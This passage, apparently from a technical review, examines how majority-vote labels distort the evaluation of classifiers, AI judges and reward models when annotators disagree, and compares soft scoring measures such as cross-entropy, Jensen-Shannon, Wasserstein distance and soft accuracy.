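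Majority labels have another weakness when different people judge different items. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues describe two sentences that contain the same phrase. Most of the annotators who see the first sentence find the phrase offensive, and most of those who see the second do not. The gold standard then has opposite labels for similar content, even though each annotator may have been consistent. A model that gives both sentences the same label will be marked wrong on one of them because of how the items were assigned to annotators.

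### Basile's simulation

Basile supported his proposal with a simulation, using invented data to keep out real-world noise. Ten annotators, in two groups of five, label 1,000 items as 0 or 1. Each item consists of 100 yes-or-no features. Two settings control the labels:

- Difficulty determines how likely an annotator is to label an item wrongly.
- Subjectivity determines how likely an item is to be subjective. On a subjective item, the label depends on the annotator's group, unless the annotator makes a mistake.

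The features correlate with the labels but contain 20 percent random noise, so a classifier should be about 80 percent accurate when both settings are zero. Basile varied each setting from 0 to 0.4 in steps of 0.1 and ran every combination ten times, for 250 runs.

Basile used a small neural network with two hidden layers of ten nodes. To cross-validate it, he split the data into ten parts, trained on nine, tested on the tenth, and repeated this until every part had served as the test. In the first experiment, he trained and tested the network on the majority labels. In the second, he trained and tested a separate network on each annotator's labels, then averaged the ten accuracies.

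With majority labels, accuracy fell as difficulty rose, but this relationship weakened as the task became more subjective. With individual labels, the relationship was much clearer and repeated runs gave more similar results. Basile concluded that standard evaluation mixes up difficulty and subjectivity, and that all the annotators' opinions matter for a fairer evaluation. Basile and colleagues later described the result as a "more stable" evaluation.

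Part of this stability comes from averaging. If a classifier's true accuracy is 80 percent, its measured accuracy on 1,000 items varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 1.3 percentage points. The mean of ten independent measurements has a standard deviation of 0.4 points. Basile's ten networks shared the same items, so their scores weren't independent and averaging would have reduced the variation by less. Still, the averaged scores would probably have varied less even if individual labels were no better for testing.

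The clearer relationship with difficulty is also to be expected, because individual labels contain all of the annotators' mistakes. If each annotator is wrong 20 percent of the time on a purely objective task, a model that labels every item correctly agrees with 80 percent of the individual labels. It agrees with about 98 percent of the majority labels (with ties broken at random), since mistakes mostly cancel out in a vote of ten. If each annotator is wrong 40 percent of the time, the model agrees with 60 percent of the individual labels and 73 percent of the majority labels. Its accuracy on individual labels therefore follows difficulty closely, even though it is always correct. Real annotators make such mistakes too. Xu and Jurgens cite a study of four language tasks in which people contradicted their own earlier answers about 25 percent of the time.

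Another problem is that the two groups are the same size. If they give opposite labels to a subjective item and nobody makes a mistake, the vote is five to five, and Basile doesn't explain how he broke such ties. At the highest subjectivity setting, ties could affect up to 40 percent of the items, and any label chosen for them would be arbitrary. With groups of six and four, the majority label would be the larger group's view, which a network might learn as easily as one person's. Some of the instability he found may therefore come from the ties.

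The most serious limitation is that Basile changed the training labels and the test labels together. The first experiment used majority labels for both and the second used individual labels for both, so the difference in results can't be attributed to the test set. He could have isolated the test set's effect by training the ten networks once and scoring them twice, comparing their merged predictions with the majority labels and their separate predictions with the individual labels.

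Stability is also not the same as validity. Models C and V score 100 and 90 percent on majority labels whichever table is true, so these scores are uninformative. The simulation illustrates that difficulty differs from subjectivity, but it contains no competing models, so it can't show that majority labels rank the wrong one first. Basile's extended version of the paper, published in 2021, adds an experiment on real hate speech data, but its abstract presents this as evidence about explaining a model's predictions. The case for his third proposition rests on the argument from validity, which doesn't depend on a simulation.

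### When a product needs one decision

A platform has to leave a post up or take it down, however many views its users hold. If the product is a single decision, it seems reasonable to test single decisions. Some perspectivists partly agree. In *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing*, Basile, Cabitza and colleagues (2021) distinguish weak perspectivism, which collects many opinions but may then reduce them to one label, from strong perspectivism, which keeps all the labels for training or testing. They don't dispute that a single label may be the best output for a system that supports human decisions.

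But a single decision doesn't have to follow the majority. Suppose a platform hides a tweet if at least two of the five annotators would find it offensive. It should then hide tweets 7 to 10 in both tables. Model V's predictions lead to the right decision on all ten tweets and Model C's on only six, although Model C had the perfect score on majority labels.

Now suppose the platform hides a tweet only if both B1 and B2 find it offensive, perhaps because they belong to the group that the tweets target. In Table 1, Model V is right on all ten tweets and Model C on six. In Table 2, the scores are reversed. A product needs test labels that follow its own decision rule, so majority labels are the right test only for a product that decides by majority vote. Dataset makers can't know every future user's rule, but if they keep the individual judgments, users can work out the labels they need.

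Developers can also choose the rule at the end, as Gordon and colleagues did by letting users select the jury. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues suggest that an international platform could train one model of many annotators and adjust its decisions to local values without retraining it. In both cases, testing the final decisions would check only one rule or jury, while testing the individual predictions would also be useful for other rules or juries.

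When a system generates text, annotators' disagreements may not need to be settled by a vote. Fleisig and colleagues imagine one annotator who prefers an answer because it is concise and another who prefers a different answer because it is not discriminatory. A third answer could be both, and might please everyone. A majority label that records which of the first two answers won would be of little use for judging the third.

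### Good scores on majority labels

If perspective-aware models also predict majority labels well, the unfairness may not matter much in practice. The multi-task model of Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues beat an ordinary classifier at predicting the majority label for hate speech. *Beyond Majority Voting* reports similar results on a larger scale. Of the 39 datasets in its results summary, the classifier trained on majority labels scored highest on only three. On sentiment, that classifier's average macro F1 was 42.7, compared with 55.1 for the best method based on clusters of annotators.

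The sentiment result is weaker than it looks because the cluster method's overall lead depends on four datasets from which the ordinary classifier apparently learned nothing useful. In the Kinyarwanda data, 40 percent of the texts are neutral, so a model that called every text neutral would have a macro F1 of about 19. The ordinary classifier scored 19.2. Its scores for Nigerian Pidgin, Mozambican Portuguese and Yorùbá also match those of a model that always gives the most common label. On the other eight languages, the ordinary classifier averages 52.6 and the cluster method 48.3. This comparison favours the ordinary classifier, since it leaves out only that classifier's failures.

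Even a convincing lead would not answer Basile, since he already allows that such models can do well. What matters for validity is whether the score reflects how well they predict different people, and the hate speech results give some reason for doubt:

| Model | F1 on majority labels | F1 on individual labels |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 57.3 | not reported |
| Separate model for each annotator | 53.5 | 60.9 |
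| One model with a joint output for all annotators | 56.9 | 60.7 |
| One model with an output layer for each annotator | 59.5 | 63.2 |

The two columns measure different tasks, so only comparisons within each column are informative. On majority labels, the separate models score 3.4 points lower than the model with a joint output, but on individual labels they are level with it. A researcher who saw only the majority-label scores might have rejected the separate models for predicting individual annotators badly, when their weakness was in predicting the majority vote. The model with an output layer for each annotator comes first in both columns, so here the majority labels did identify the best model.

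### Giving every judgment equal weight

Basile wants differing opinions to count equally, and his simulation gives each annotator's accuracy the same weight. Equal weighting is a value judgment, and it won't suit every task.

Majority voting is a value judgment too, as Xu and Jurgens point out about merging labels in general. It gives everyone an equal vote but not an equal effect on the test. In Table 1, the majority labels would be the same if B1 and B2 had never taken part. Unaggregated test data, by contrast, don't commit anyone to a particular weighting. A researcher who thinks B1's opinion should count twice can score models that way, and a critic can recalculate the scores with equal weights.

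Weighting annotators equally may also help minorities less than Basile hopes. Model C's average of 84 percent in Table 1 combines 100 percent for each A annotator with 60 percent each for B1 and B2. If the panel had 95 people who judged like the A group and five who judged like the B group, the average would be 98 percent, and Model C would still get every dissent wrong. A score based on individual judgments can therefore hide dissenters almost as much as a majority label does, unless researchers also report the model's score for each person or group.

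Real models show this unevenness. Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, trained 15 algorithms on 46 English datasets and compared the errors across annotators. They measured a person's disagreement as the average share of other annotators who gave the same item a different label. Squared error rose by 0.025 for each standard deviation of extra disagreement, on a scale where 1 is the largest possible error. With yes-or-no labels and predictions, that would mean 2.5 more mistakes per hundred judgments. The number of labels a person had provided made no significant difference.

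Lowmanstone and colleagues describe this as a bias toward people with popular opinions. Carelessness could produce the same pattern, because someone who answers at random will often disagree with others and be impossible to predict. The study relied on the original dataset makers to ensure that the labels reflected people's true judgments. It also didn't use large language models to predict the labels directly, because in preliminary tests they were too expensive and no more accurate. The finding is still a good reason to look beyond the average, whether the people with high error rates are careless or hold a minority view.

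### Annotators and the people affected

Basile claims only that an unaggregated test would be fair to the perspectives in the test data. The people affected by a model's decisions may have other perspectives. According to Fleisig and colleagues, American workers on Mechanical Turk are younger and more often White than the US population. They add that a few very active workers can supply much of a dataset, and that a small panel may include nobody with the relevant background. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues cite interviews about gang-related tweets, in which annotators from the communities concerned drew on their own experience and chose different labels than graduate students did. Few people from such communities work on general crowdsourcing platforms, and those who do would usually be outvoted.

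This objection applies to majority labels at least as much as to individual ones. With individual labels, researchers can partly correct for an unrepresentative panel if they know who the annotators are. Suppose that Table 1 is true, and that people who judge like B1 and B2 make up 70 percent of a platform's users but only 40 percent of the panel. Weighting the two groups by their share of users lowers Model C's score from 84 to 72 percent and raises Model V's from 98 to 99 percent. The majority opinion on tweets 7 to 10 also changes to "offensive", so Model C would be right on six of the ten tweets instead of all ten. Researchers could not have made this correction from the published majority labels.

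Weighting requires information about annotators' backgrounds, which most hate speech datasets lack. It also assumes that a group's members on the panel judge like its members outside the panel. If just two people, B1 and B2, stand for 70 percent of a platform's users, a mistake or peculiar habit of either one counts as the opinion of more than a third of the users.

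## How far scores and rankings change on real data

The constructed example of models C and V shows that majority labels can rank models in the wrong order, but not how often this happens. Several studies have used real data, but their results mix three easily confused effects.

Suppose five annotators split three to two on each of 100 tweets, and a model always gives the majority's answer. It scores 100 percent on majority labels, but 40 percent of the individual judgments go against it, so the score overstates how many people agree with it. Now suppose a sixth person, who judges like the other five, labels the same tweets. However careful they are, they will match the majority on only about 60. This low score is a false ceiling, because the person is as competent as the panel. Neither effect has to change the ranking of models, which stays the same if, for example, every model loses ten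 points.

### Inflated scores on toxic comments

*The Disagreement Deconvolution* (Gordon, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) provides an early measurement of inflated scores. Its main dataset, published by Google's Jigsaw unit, contains 1.8 million online comments, each rated for toxicity by 4 to 10 people. The usual score for this task is ROC AUC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen toxic comment as more toxic than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gets 1. The best published model had reached 0.95, so the problem looked almost solved.

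Gordon and colleagues wanted to compare models with what each rater really thought, without counting slips. They define a person's primary label as the one that person would give most often if they judged the same item many times and forgot their earlier answers. The method estimates primary labels in four steps:

1. Find out how often people contradict themselves. Raters had judged some comments twice, which gave 100,696 repeated judgments. Among comments that 55 to 60 percent of raters called toxic, people changed their answer 29.1 percent of the time.
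2. Turn this into a slip rate. Two answers differ when exactly one of them is a slip. If each answer has probability p of being a slip, that happens with probability 2p(1 − p). Setting this to 0.291 gives p = 0.176.
3. Correct the votes. If a share s of people would usually say "toxic", the expected share of "toxic" votes is s(1 − p) + (1 − s)p. For a comment with six such votes out of ten, s is 0.65.
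4. Draw ten labels for each comment from the corrected shares, and score the model's answer against each of them.

The paper's worked example sets aside 18 percent of the labels as slips and gives 54 percent "toxic" and 28 percent "not toxic". Those figures don't follow from the paper's formula, but their ratio is nearly the same as the one the formula gives.

Where nobody had judged an item twice, Gordon and colleagues estimated the slip rate by measuring how well a statistical model could predict each person's labels from those of similar people. They acknowledge that this works poorly for people whose stable views don't match any group's. The method tends to count such views as slips.

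They then scored an imaginary classifier, the "oracle", which always gives the majority label and so has a perfect score on an ordinary test:

| Task | Measure | Majority labels | All individual labels | Estimated primary labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | ROC AUC | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Credibility of articles | Accuracy | 100% | 49.1% | 62.6% |
| Adult content on web pages | Accuracy | 100% | 79.1% | 79.5% |
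| Objects in small photographs | Accuracy | 100% | 90.1% | 91.1% |
| Meaning of an ambiguous word | Accuracy | 100% | 98.7% | 99.7% |

The scores drop far more on toxicity and credibility than on photographs and word meanings, as Basile's distinction between subjective and objective tasks would suggest. The credibility figure is the least certain because it is based on only 50 articles, without repeated judgments.

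A real toxicity classifier's score dropped from 0.973 to 0.726. Its recall fell from 0.827 to 0.499, while its precision hardly changed (0.527 to 0.514). It scored only 0.008 below the oracle, so almost all of the drop reflects disagreement among raters rather than poor performance by the classifier.

The oracle's accuracy is the highest possible for a classifier that makes the same prediction for everyone, but its ROC AUC is not, although Gordon and colleagues describe its scores as the highest that any classifier could reach. The oracle outputs only yes or no, so it can't rank a disputed comment above a harmless one if most people find neither toxic. In a dataset with equal numbers of comments that 0, 40 and 80 percent of people find toxic, the oracle's ROC AUC is 0.78, but a model that outputs those percentages gets 0.87. The oracle's 0.73 for toxicity is therefore not a limit for better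 models.

The correction is also rough. On toxicity, the method for data without repeated judgments gives the oracle 0.81 instead of 0.73. Gordon and colleagues checked their main method on 577 comments that some people had rated at least three times, taking each person's most frequent answer as the truth. Compared with using the raw labels, the correction closed 27 percent of the gap in accuracy and 36 percent of the gap in ROC AUC. They tested only one real classifier, so they have no evidence about rankings.

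### Majorities that change with more votes

The deconvolution takes the majority label as given. Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, tested whether that label would change if more people voted. They collected 100 new judgments for each of 4,645 items from three inference datasets and called the result ChaosNLI. To keep out careless workers, they set an entry test and mixed in items with known answers throughout. About 40 percent of applicants failed the entry test for two of the datasets.

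One item describes a woman sitting on a bench wearing headphones, and annotators must judge whether she is listening to music. In the original data, three of five people said this followed from the description. Of the 100 new annotators, 93 said it might or might not be true. On another item, about a person gliding with a huge parachute, the new annotators split exactly 50 to 50 on whether the person was "falling to safety".

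Nie and colleagues chose to relabel only the SNLI and MNLI items on which just three of the five original annotators had agreed. The majority label changed for 25.0 percent of these items in SNLI and 31.8 percent in MNLI. The changed labels make up 3.8 and 5.1 percent of the full test sets, though a few more might have changed if they had relabeled the other items too. They relabeled every item in a third dataset, αNLI, and 10.6 percent of the labels changed, but each original label there came from one person.

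Replacing the old majority labels with the new ones raised some of the models' scores and lowered others. The accuracy of RoBERTa-large, one of the best models at the time, rose from 74.9 to 78.7 percent on the SNLI items and fell from 67.4 to 63.5 percent on the MNLI items.

Agreement among annotators made a much larger difference to accuracy. When Nie and colleagues grouped items by how much the 100 annotators agreed, accuracy fell from about 90 percent in the group with the most agreement to about 50 percent in the group with the least. Since most of the remaining errors were on disputed items, they questioned whether it was worth improving or comparing models on those items. They recommended testing models against the distribution of human answers instead.

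Newer models also match the majority label less often when annotators disagree. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that a version of Anthropic's Sonnet matched the majority on 89 percent of unanimous MNLI items and on 61 percent of those with a bare three-vote majority. Researchers still use ChaosNLI, for example in *SHALA-LLM* (2026), a paper on adapting language models to ambiguous labels.

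### Why experts can score badly

Elangovan and colleagues offer an explanation for such drops. If 60 percent of experts choose the majority label for an item, another expert from the same group has a 60 percent chance of choosing it, and so an expected accuracy of 60 percent on such items. The chance that this expert gets at least 80 out of 100 such items right is less than one in 50,000. With 90 percent agreement, that chance is 99 percent.

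F1 can fall much further when positive cases are rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 X-rays show a disease and an expert matches the majority 90 percent of the time, for both healthy and diseased patients. The expert finds 9 of the 10 cases but raises 99 false alarms. Precision is 9/108, or 0.08, and F1 is 0.15.

To test the explanation, Elangovan and colleagues used 500 chest X-rays on which five radiologists had voted. Three other radiologists and four AI models then answered the same questions. Averaged over the conditions, the three radiologists were 95 percent accurate where the panel was unanimous and 63 percent accurate where it had split three to two, close to the predicted 60. The figures below are for support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers:

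| Panel's vote | X-rays | Radiologists' accuracy | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three to two | 50 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| Four to one | 105 | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Unanimous | 345 | 0.98 | 0.72 | 0.72 |

The radiologists outscored the models by 26 points on the unanimous X-rays but by only 5 to 7 points on the most disputed ones. A test with many disputed X-rays would therefore make these models look almost as good as radiologists. When the vote was four to one, the radiologists scored 90 percent rather than the 80 percent the formula predicts, perhaps because some of the lone dissents were accidental errors. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested.

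Another of the paper's examples is weaker. For enlarged hearts, Gemini 3 and the radiologists have nearly the same F1 overall (0.66 and 0.68), but on the 162 unanimous X-rays Gemini 3 scores 0.35 and the radiologists score 0.70. Only about six of those X-rays show an enlarged heart, so a few answers could account for the difference.

Elangovan and colleagues go too far when they apply the 60 percent limit to any classifier, human or machine. A model doesn't have to answer like one randomly chosen expert, and in simulations by Richie and colleagues, models scored higher than the rate at which annotators agreed with each other. In ChaosNLI, a second panel of 100 people matched the first panel's majority on 86 to 97 percent of the items both panels judged. A good model can therefore exceed one expert's score, which is another reason not to treat that score as a ceiling.

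The paper also argues that soft labels have the same problem, so an expert can look no better than a coin toss even when researchers score answers against the spread of votes. It infers this from the coin-toss reasoning and doesn't test it. The claim is plausible for one person, who gives one answer and can't express a 60–40 split, but it doesn't hold in general for a model or a panel that outputs shares. Nie and colleagues compared the answers of their two panels using the Jensen-Shannon distance, which is 0 for identical shares and 1 for shares with no overlap. The distances were between 0.04 and 0.07, compared with 0.30 to 0.38 for giving every label an equal share, which requires no knowledge of the item.

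The warning is partly right, however. If people split evenly on every item in a test, a model that always predicts an even split gets a perfect soft score, whatever the items contain. Soft scores are informative only if the test also contains items that people agree on. The argument also assumes that experts are interchangeable. If the same people dissent each time, as B1 and B2 do in the first invented table, a model that predicts each person's label could be right about all of them, even when the votes are close.

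### When the order of models changes

Merging votes into majority labels gives a close vote the same weight as a unanimous one, which can reverse a ranking. Suppose five people compare chatbots A and B on 100 prompts. They prefer A by three votes to two on 60 prompts and B by five to none on the other 40. A wins 60 to 40 on majority labels, but B gets 320 of the 500 votes.

Nie and colleagues compared nine models' accuracy with how closely the models' probabilities matched the spread of human answers. They saw no apparent correlation, but their published figures are more mixed. The table gives the rank correlation between accuracy on the new majority labels and closeness in Jensen-Shannon distance. A value of 1 means both measures put the models in the same order, and 0 means the orders are unrelated.

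| Items from | Rank correlation | Most accurate model | Model closest to the human shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| αNLI | 0.97 | ALBERT | RoBERTa-large |
| SNLI | 0.73 | RoBERTa-large | BART |
| MNLI | −0.10 | RoBERTa-large | BERT-base |

On αNLI, the only dataset not chosen for disagreement, the two model rankings are almost the same. On MNLI they are unrelated, but all nine models were further from the human answers than an equal split across the labels would have been, so the ranking is weak evidence of which model understood the disagreement best. The result on αNLI also depends on the measure, as the correlation falls from 0.97 to zero with KL divergence, which penalizes overconfidence more heavily.

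Scoring disputed items only against majority labels can also mislead researchers about which model is better. Elangovan and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 appeared to beat Gemini 3 on X-rays on which annotators split three to two, although Gemini 3 was better on the unanimous ones. But on all three natural language inference datasets they used, four language models ranked in the same order on disputed and unanimous items, apart from one tie. On one of these datasets, MNLI, the gap between the best and worst models was smaller on disputed items (11 points) than on unanimous ones (20 points).

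In *Rethinking Ground Truth*, Ruiz, Agustoslu and Schwemmer (2025) tested video-capable models on 300 TikTok posts about a German state election. Annotators had answered five yes-or-no questions about each post. They largely agreed on whether a post was political and whether it concerned Saxony, and the researchers scored the models' answers to these questions by F1 on majority labels. They agreed less on whether a post was intolerant, entertaining or thought-provoking. For those questions, the researchers used the Brier score, here the average squared difference between the predicted and actual shares of "yes" answers, and a measure of the distance between the shares.

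| Model | F1 on "concerns Saxony" (higher is better) | Brier score on "intolerant" (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 4 billion parameters | 0.42 | 0.37 |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 0.76 | 0.17 |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 0.74 | 0.31 |
| Qwen 2.5 VL, 3 billion | 0.52 | 0.23 |
| Qwen 2.5 VL, 7 billion | 0.40 | 0.12 |
| Qwen 2.5 VL, 72 billion | 0.84 | 0.20 |

Ruiz and colleagues conclude that larger models do best where people agree, while medium-sized ones often do better where people disagree. Their evidence for a change in ranking is thin. The medium-sized Gemma was about as good as the largest even on the questions where people agree. The largest Qwen lost its lead over the other Qwen models on only one of the three disputed questions, intolerance. More importantly, the agreed and disputed halves of the study use different questions as well as different measures. A model can be good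 at recognizing Saxon politics and bad at recognizing intolerance for reasons unrelated to aggregation. Scoring the answers about intolerance against majority labels as well would have shown whether the labels made the difference.

### AI judges and forced choices

Developers often use a language model, called an AI judge, to rate other models' output in place of people. They usually pick the judge that most often matches the majority of human raters. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) argues that this method can select the wrong judge when raters have to choose one answer but would accept several.

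Suppose people must say whether a chatbot's reply is toxic. They all think both "yes" and "no" are defensible, but most say "no" when forced to choose. Judge X also accepts both answers but says "yes" when forced to choose. Judge Y accepts only "no". Y matches the majority label and X doesn't, even though X shares the people's view that both answers are defensible. A company that wants to hide every reply that most people could reasonably call toxic should choose X.

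Researchers can't detect this mistake from the forced answers, because people who accepted only "no" would have cast the same votes. Guerdan and colleagues prove that the options must cover every case for researchers to recover which answers people would have accepted, for example by including a "maybe" for those who find both answers reasonable. They also prove that two scoring methods can rank some pair of judges in opposite orders unless one score always rises with the other.

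They tested five judges on online comments rated for toxicity. The data contains only forced choices, so they had to assume how many people who didn't choose "toxic" would also have accepted that answer. The table shows how often a judge's decision to hide a comment matched the decision that follows from people's answers.

| Assumed share who would also accept "toxic" | Judge chosen on majority labels | Best judge |
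|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.61 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 0.61 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) |
| 10% | 0.66 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 0.66 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) |
| 20% | 0.68 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 0.68 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) |
| 30% | 0.55 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 0.84 (Mistral Small) |
| 40% | 0.42 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 1.00 (Mistral Small) |

Choosing by majority label gives the best judge in the first three rows and the wrong one in the last two, so the reversal depends on an assumption that nobody has checked for these data. Mistral Small's win is also less impressive than it looks, because its match with people's decisions rises from 0.06 in the first row to 1.00 in the last, as it would for a judge that called nearly every comment toxic. Two of the scores based on shares of answers also led to the wrong choice in the first row, where they ranked Mistral Small highest even though it matched people's decisions only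 6 percent of the time.

The final version, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, has broader evidence from 11 real rating tasks and nine commercial language models. In the worst case, the judge chosen by the standard method performed 31 percent worse than the one chosen using all the answers people would accept.

In the earlier version's simulations, raters' ordinary mistakes had less effect on which judge came first than forced choices did. Mistakes lower all the judges' scores, so they have little effect on the ranking. Forced choices can lower some judges' scores and raise others', depending on which answer each judge favors when two are acceptable.

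AI judges also pick winners when people disagree about which answer is better. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied two datasets in which several people compared or rated two chatbot answers to the same prompt. In one dataset, MultiPref, annotators disagreed about which answer was better in 39 percent of the pairs, even after the researchers left out cases where nobody had a strong preference. The reasons were often matters of taste, such as how long an answer should be. For example, when asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, one chatbot wrote 356 words and another wrote 53.

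In MultiPref, an AI judge that could declare a tie named a winner about as often for pairs on which annotators disagreed (73.8 percent) as for pairs on which they agreed (73.1 percent). In HelpSteer2, it named a winner somewhat less often when annotators disagreed (57.3 percent) than when they agreed (64.6 percent).

These forced verdicts can penalize a chatbot for a reasonable policy. WildBench is a benchmark scored by an AI judge, and Zhang and colleagues examined the 50 of its prompts whose answers they predicted would divide people most. For 21 of the prompts, some chatbots complied and others refused, and the judge preferred compliance every time. In six cases a chatbot asked what the user meant by an unclear request, and it lost five of them. A chatbot designed to refuse whenever some users would consider an answer unsafe will therefore lose points. They didn't recalculate the whole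 leaderboard, so it isn't clear how many chatbots would change places.

They recommend removing divisive prompts from general benchmarks. That would stop judges from declaring false winners, but it would also remove the prompts needed to test whether a chatbot can handle disagreement.

### Tests of perspective-aware models

The studies support the three effects to different degrees, and few of them tested the kind of model that Basile had in mind:

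| Study | Inflated scores | False ceiling | Changed rankings | Models tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gordon and colleagues | Yes | Yes, for accuracy | Not tested | One ordinary classifier |
| Nie and colleagues | Mixed | Likely on disputed items | Clear on one of three sets | Nine ordinary classifiers |
| Elangovan and colleagues | Not tested | Yes, for individual experts | Sometimes, on disputed items | General-purpose AI models |
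| Ruiz and colleagues | Not tested | Not tested | Weak evidence | General-purpose AI models |
| Guerdan and colleagues | Not tested | Not tested | Yes, under some assumptions | AI judges |
| Zhang and colleagues | Not tested | Not tested | Bias against some policies | AI judges and reward models |

Zhang and colleagues studied reward models, which score a chatbot's answers so that developers can train the chatbot to give better ones. A standard reward model gives each answer one number. They built one version that predicts both the average reward and how much it varies from person to person, and another that predicts how many people would give each rating from 1 to 5. On 500 pairs of answers from each dataset, they tested how well models picked the answer that people preferred and how well they detected pairs on which people strongly disagreed. They measured detection with ROC AUC, where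 0.5 is chance.

| Reward model | MultiPref: accuracy | MultiPref: detecting disagreement | HelpSteer2: accuracy | HelpSteer2: detecting disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, trained on majority labels | 0.663 | 0.458 | 0.683 | 0.482 |
| Standard, trained on all labels | 0.648 | 0.438 | 0.678 | 0.489 |
| Average and variation | 0.664 | 0.615 | 0.684 | 0.582 |
| Share of each rating | – | – | 0.659 | 0.648 |

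The model that predicts variation is as accurate as the standard one and much better at detecting disagreement. On HelpSteer2, the model that predicts the share of each rating is the least accurate but the best at detecting disagreement, though with 500 pairs the difference in accuracy could be due to chance. Accuracy alone would give no reason to prefer either of the new models.

Zhang and colleagues calculated accuracy against every annotator's label rather than the majority label. Keeping the individual labels was therefore not enough to reveal the difference, and they also needed a score that gave models credit for predicting disagreement.

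These reward models predict how much people disagree but not who will disagree. Xu and Jurgens distinguish four kinds of prediction: a consensus label, a spread of labels, the labels of particular people, and the labels of particular groups. The studies in the table cover only the first two. The best evidence on the other two is still the hate speech comparison by Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues, but it doesn't score an ordinary classifier against individual labels. None of these researchers ranked ordinary classifiers and models of individual annotators on both merged and individual labels, which is the experiment that Basile's argument requires.

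## Ways to score a model against individual judgments

Researchers who have every annotator's label can replace hard evaluation in two ways. Soft evaluation compares the share of annotators that a model predicts for each label with the share that chose it. Annotator-level evaluation compares the model's prediction for each person with the label that person gave. These methods can rank models differently, and so can different formulas for the same method.

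### Comparing predicted and actual shares

Most soft scores measure the distance between the annotators' shares and the model's predicted shares for each item, then average over the items. In the formulas below, p is the share of annotators who chose a label and q is the share the model predicted. The example is tweet 7 from the invented tables. Two of the five annotators call it offensive, so p is 0.4 for "offensive" and 0.6 for "not offensive". Model V predicts that three of them will, so q is 0.6 for "offensive" and 0.4 for "not offensive".

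Training on soft labels minimizes cross-entropy, −Σ p ln q, which also works as a score. For model V on tweet 7, it is −0.4 ln 0.6 − 0.6 ln 0.4 = 0.75, compared with 0.67 for a perfect prediction.

Jensen-Shannon divergence compares each set of shares with the average of the two, m. The formula is ½ Σ p log₂(p/m) + ½ Σ q log₂(q/m). Here m is 0.5 for both labels and the divergence is 0.029. Its square root, 0.17, is the Jensen-Shannon distance that Nie and colleagues used.

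Manhattan distance, Σ |p − q|, is simpler. In this example it is |0.4 − 0.6| + |0.6 − 0.4| = 0.4. Half of it, the total variation distance, is the share of votes that would have to change to match the prediction, here 0.2, or one vote in five.

None of these measures accounts for the order of labels, which matters for ratings. One item in the 2025 Learning with Disagreements competition is the reply "hi" to someone who has just said "hi!". Four people rated its sarcasm from 1 to 6, giving it 1, 1, 2 and 3. Suppose one model predicts that everyone will choose 1, and another predicts that half will choose 1 and half will choose 6. Both have a Manhattan distance of 1.0, although the first is clearly closer to the ratings people gave.

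Wasserstein distance gives the two models different scores. *BoN Appetit Team at LeWiDi-2025* (2025) describes it as the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other, where work is the amount moved times how far it moves. For a rating scale, the formula is Σ |P − Q|, where P and Q are the actual and predicted shares of ratings at or below each point. The first model scores 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75 and the second scores 1.75. With only two labels, the Manhattan distance is always twice the Wasserstein distance, so the two measures rank models identically.

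Researchers have not settled on one of these measures as the standard, so *Understanding The Effect Of Temperature On Alignment With Human Opinions* (2024) uses five side by side. Barbara Plank's review, *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022), also lists entropy correlation, which checks whether a model is most uncertain about the items that divide people most.

*Interpretive Variation and Discourse Structure in Detecting Enthymemes in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026) cites evidence that models rank differently under different measures. It describes this as unsurprising, since some measures test whether a model finds the disputed items and others test how far off its predicted shares are. It also notes that a model can do well on disputed items by predicting about 0.5 for everything. Such a model would have a Manhattan distance of 0.2 on tweet 7, half that of model V, but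 1.0 on each of the six unanimous tweets.

### Problems with cross-entropy

Cross-entropy was the main soft score in the early competitions, but it can be misleading. According to *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*, Giulia Rizzi and colleagues showed in 2024 that it has several counterintuitive properties. They found Manhattan distance and Euclidean distance (the square root of the summed squared differences) more suitable for tasks with two labels. For tasks with more than two labels, they found that all the measures they studied were limited in how fairly they could compare models.

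The best possible cross-entropy score depends on how much annotators disagree. A model that correctly predicts a 40–60 split scores 0.67. A model that gives the right answer a probability of only 0.6 on a unanimous tweet scores −ln 0.6 = 0.51. Lower is better, so the less accurate prediction gets the better score. Leonardelli, Abercrombie and colleagues (2023) warn in *SemEval-2023 Task 11* that cross-entropy scores are therefore not comparable across datasets.

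They also note that the penalty depends on the values involved as well as the size of the error. If 20 percent of annotators find a tweet offensive, a model that predicts 10 percent gets a penalty of 0.545 and one that predicts 30 percent gets 0.526, though both are off by ten points.

Predictions of exactly zero cause the most trouble. Model C predicts that nobody will find tweets 7 to 10 offensive, but two people found each of them offensive, so its cross-entropy is infinite. Scoring scripts usually replace zero with a tiny number, so the penalty depends on which number the programmer chose.

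### Soft accuracy and soft F1

Kurniawan and colleagues proposed soft versions of accuracy and F1 in 2025. In *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation*, Kang and Mussmann (2026) describe soft accuracy as the overlap between the predicted and human shares. The idea comes from fuzzy set theory, in which something can belong partly to a set. To calculate the overlap, we take the smaller of p and q for each label and add the results, which gives 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8 for model V on tweet 7.

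Soft accuracy equals one minus half the Manhattan distance, so the two rank models in the same order, but soft accuracy is easier to read. If every share is 0 or 1, it becomes ordinary accuracy.

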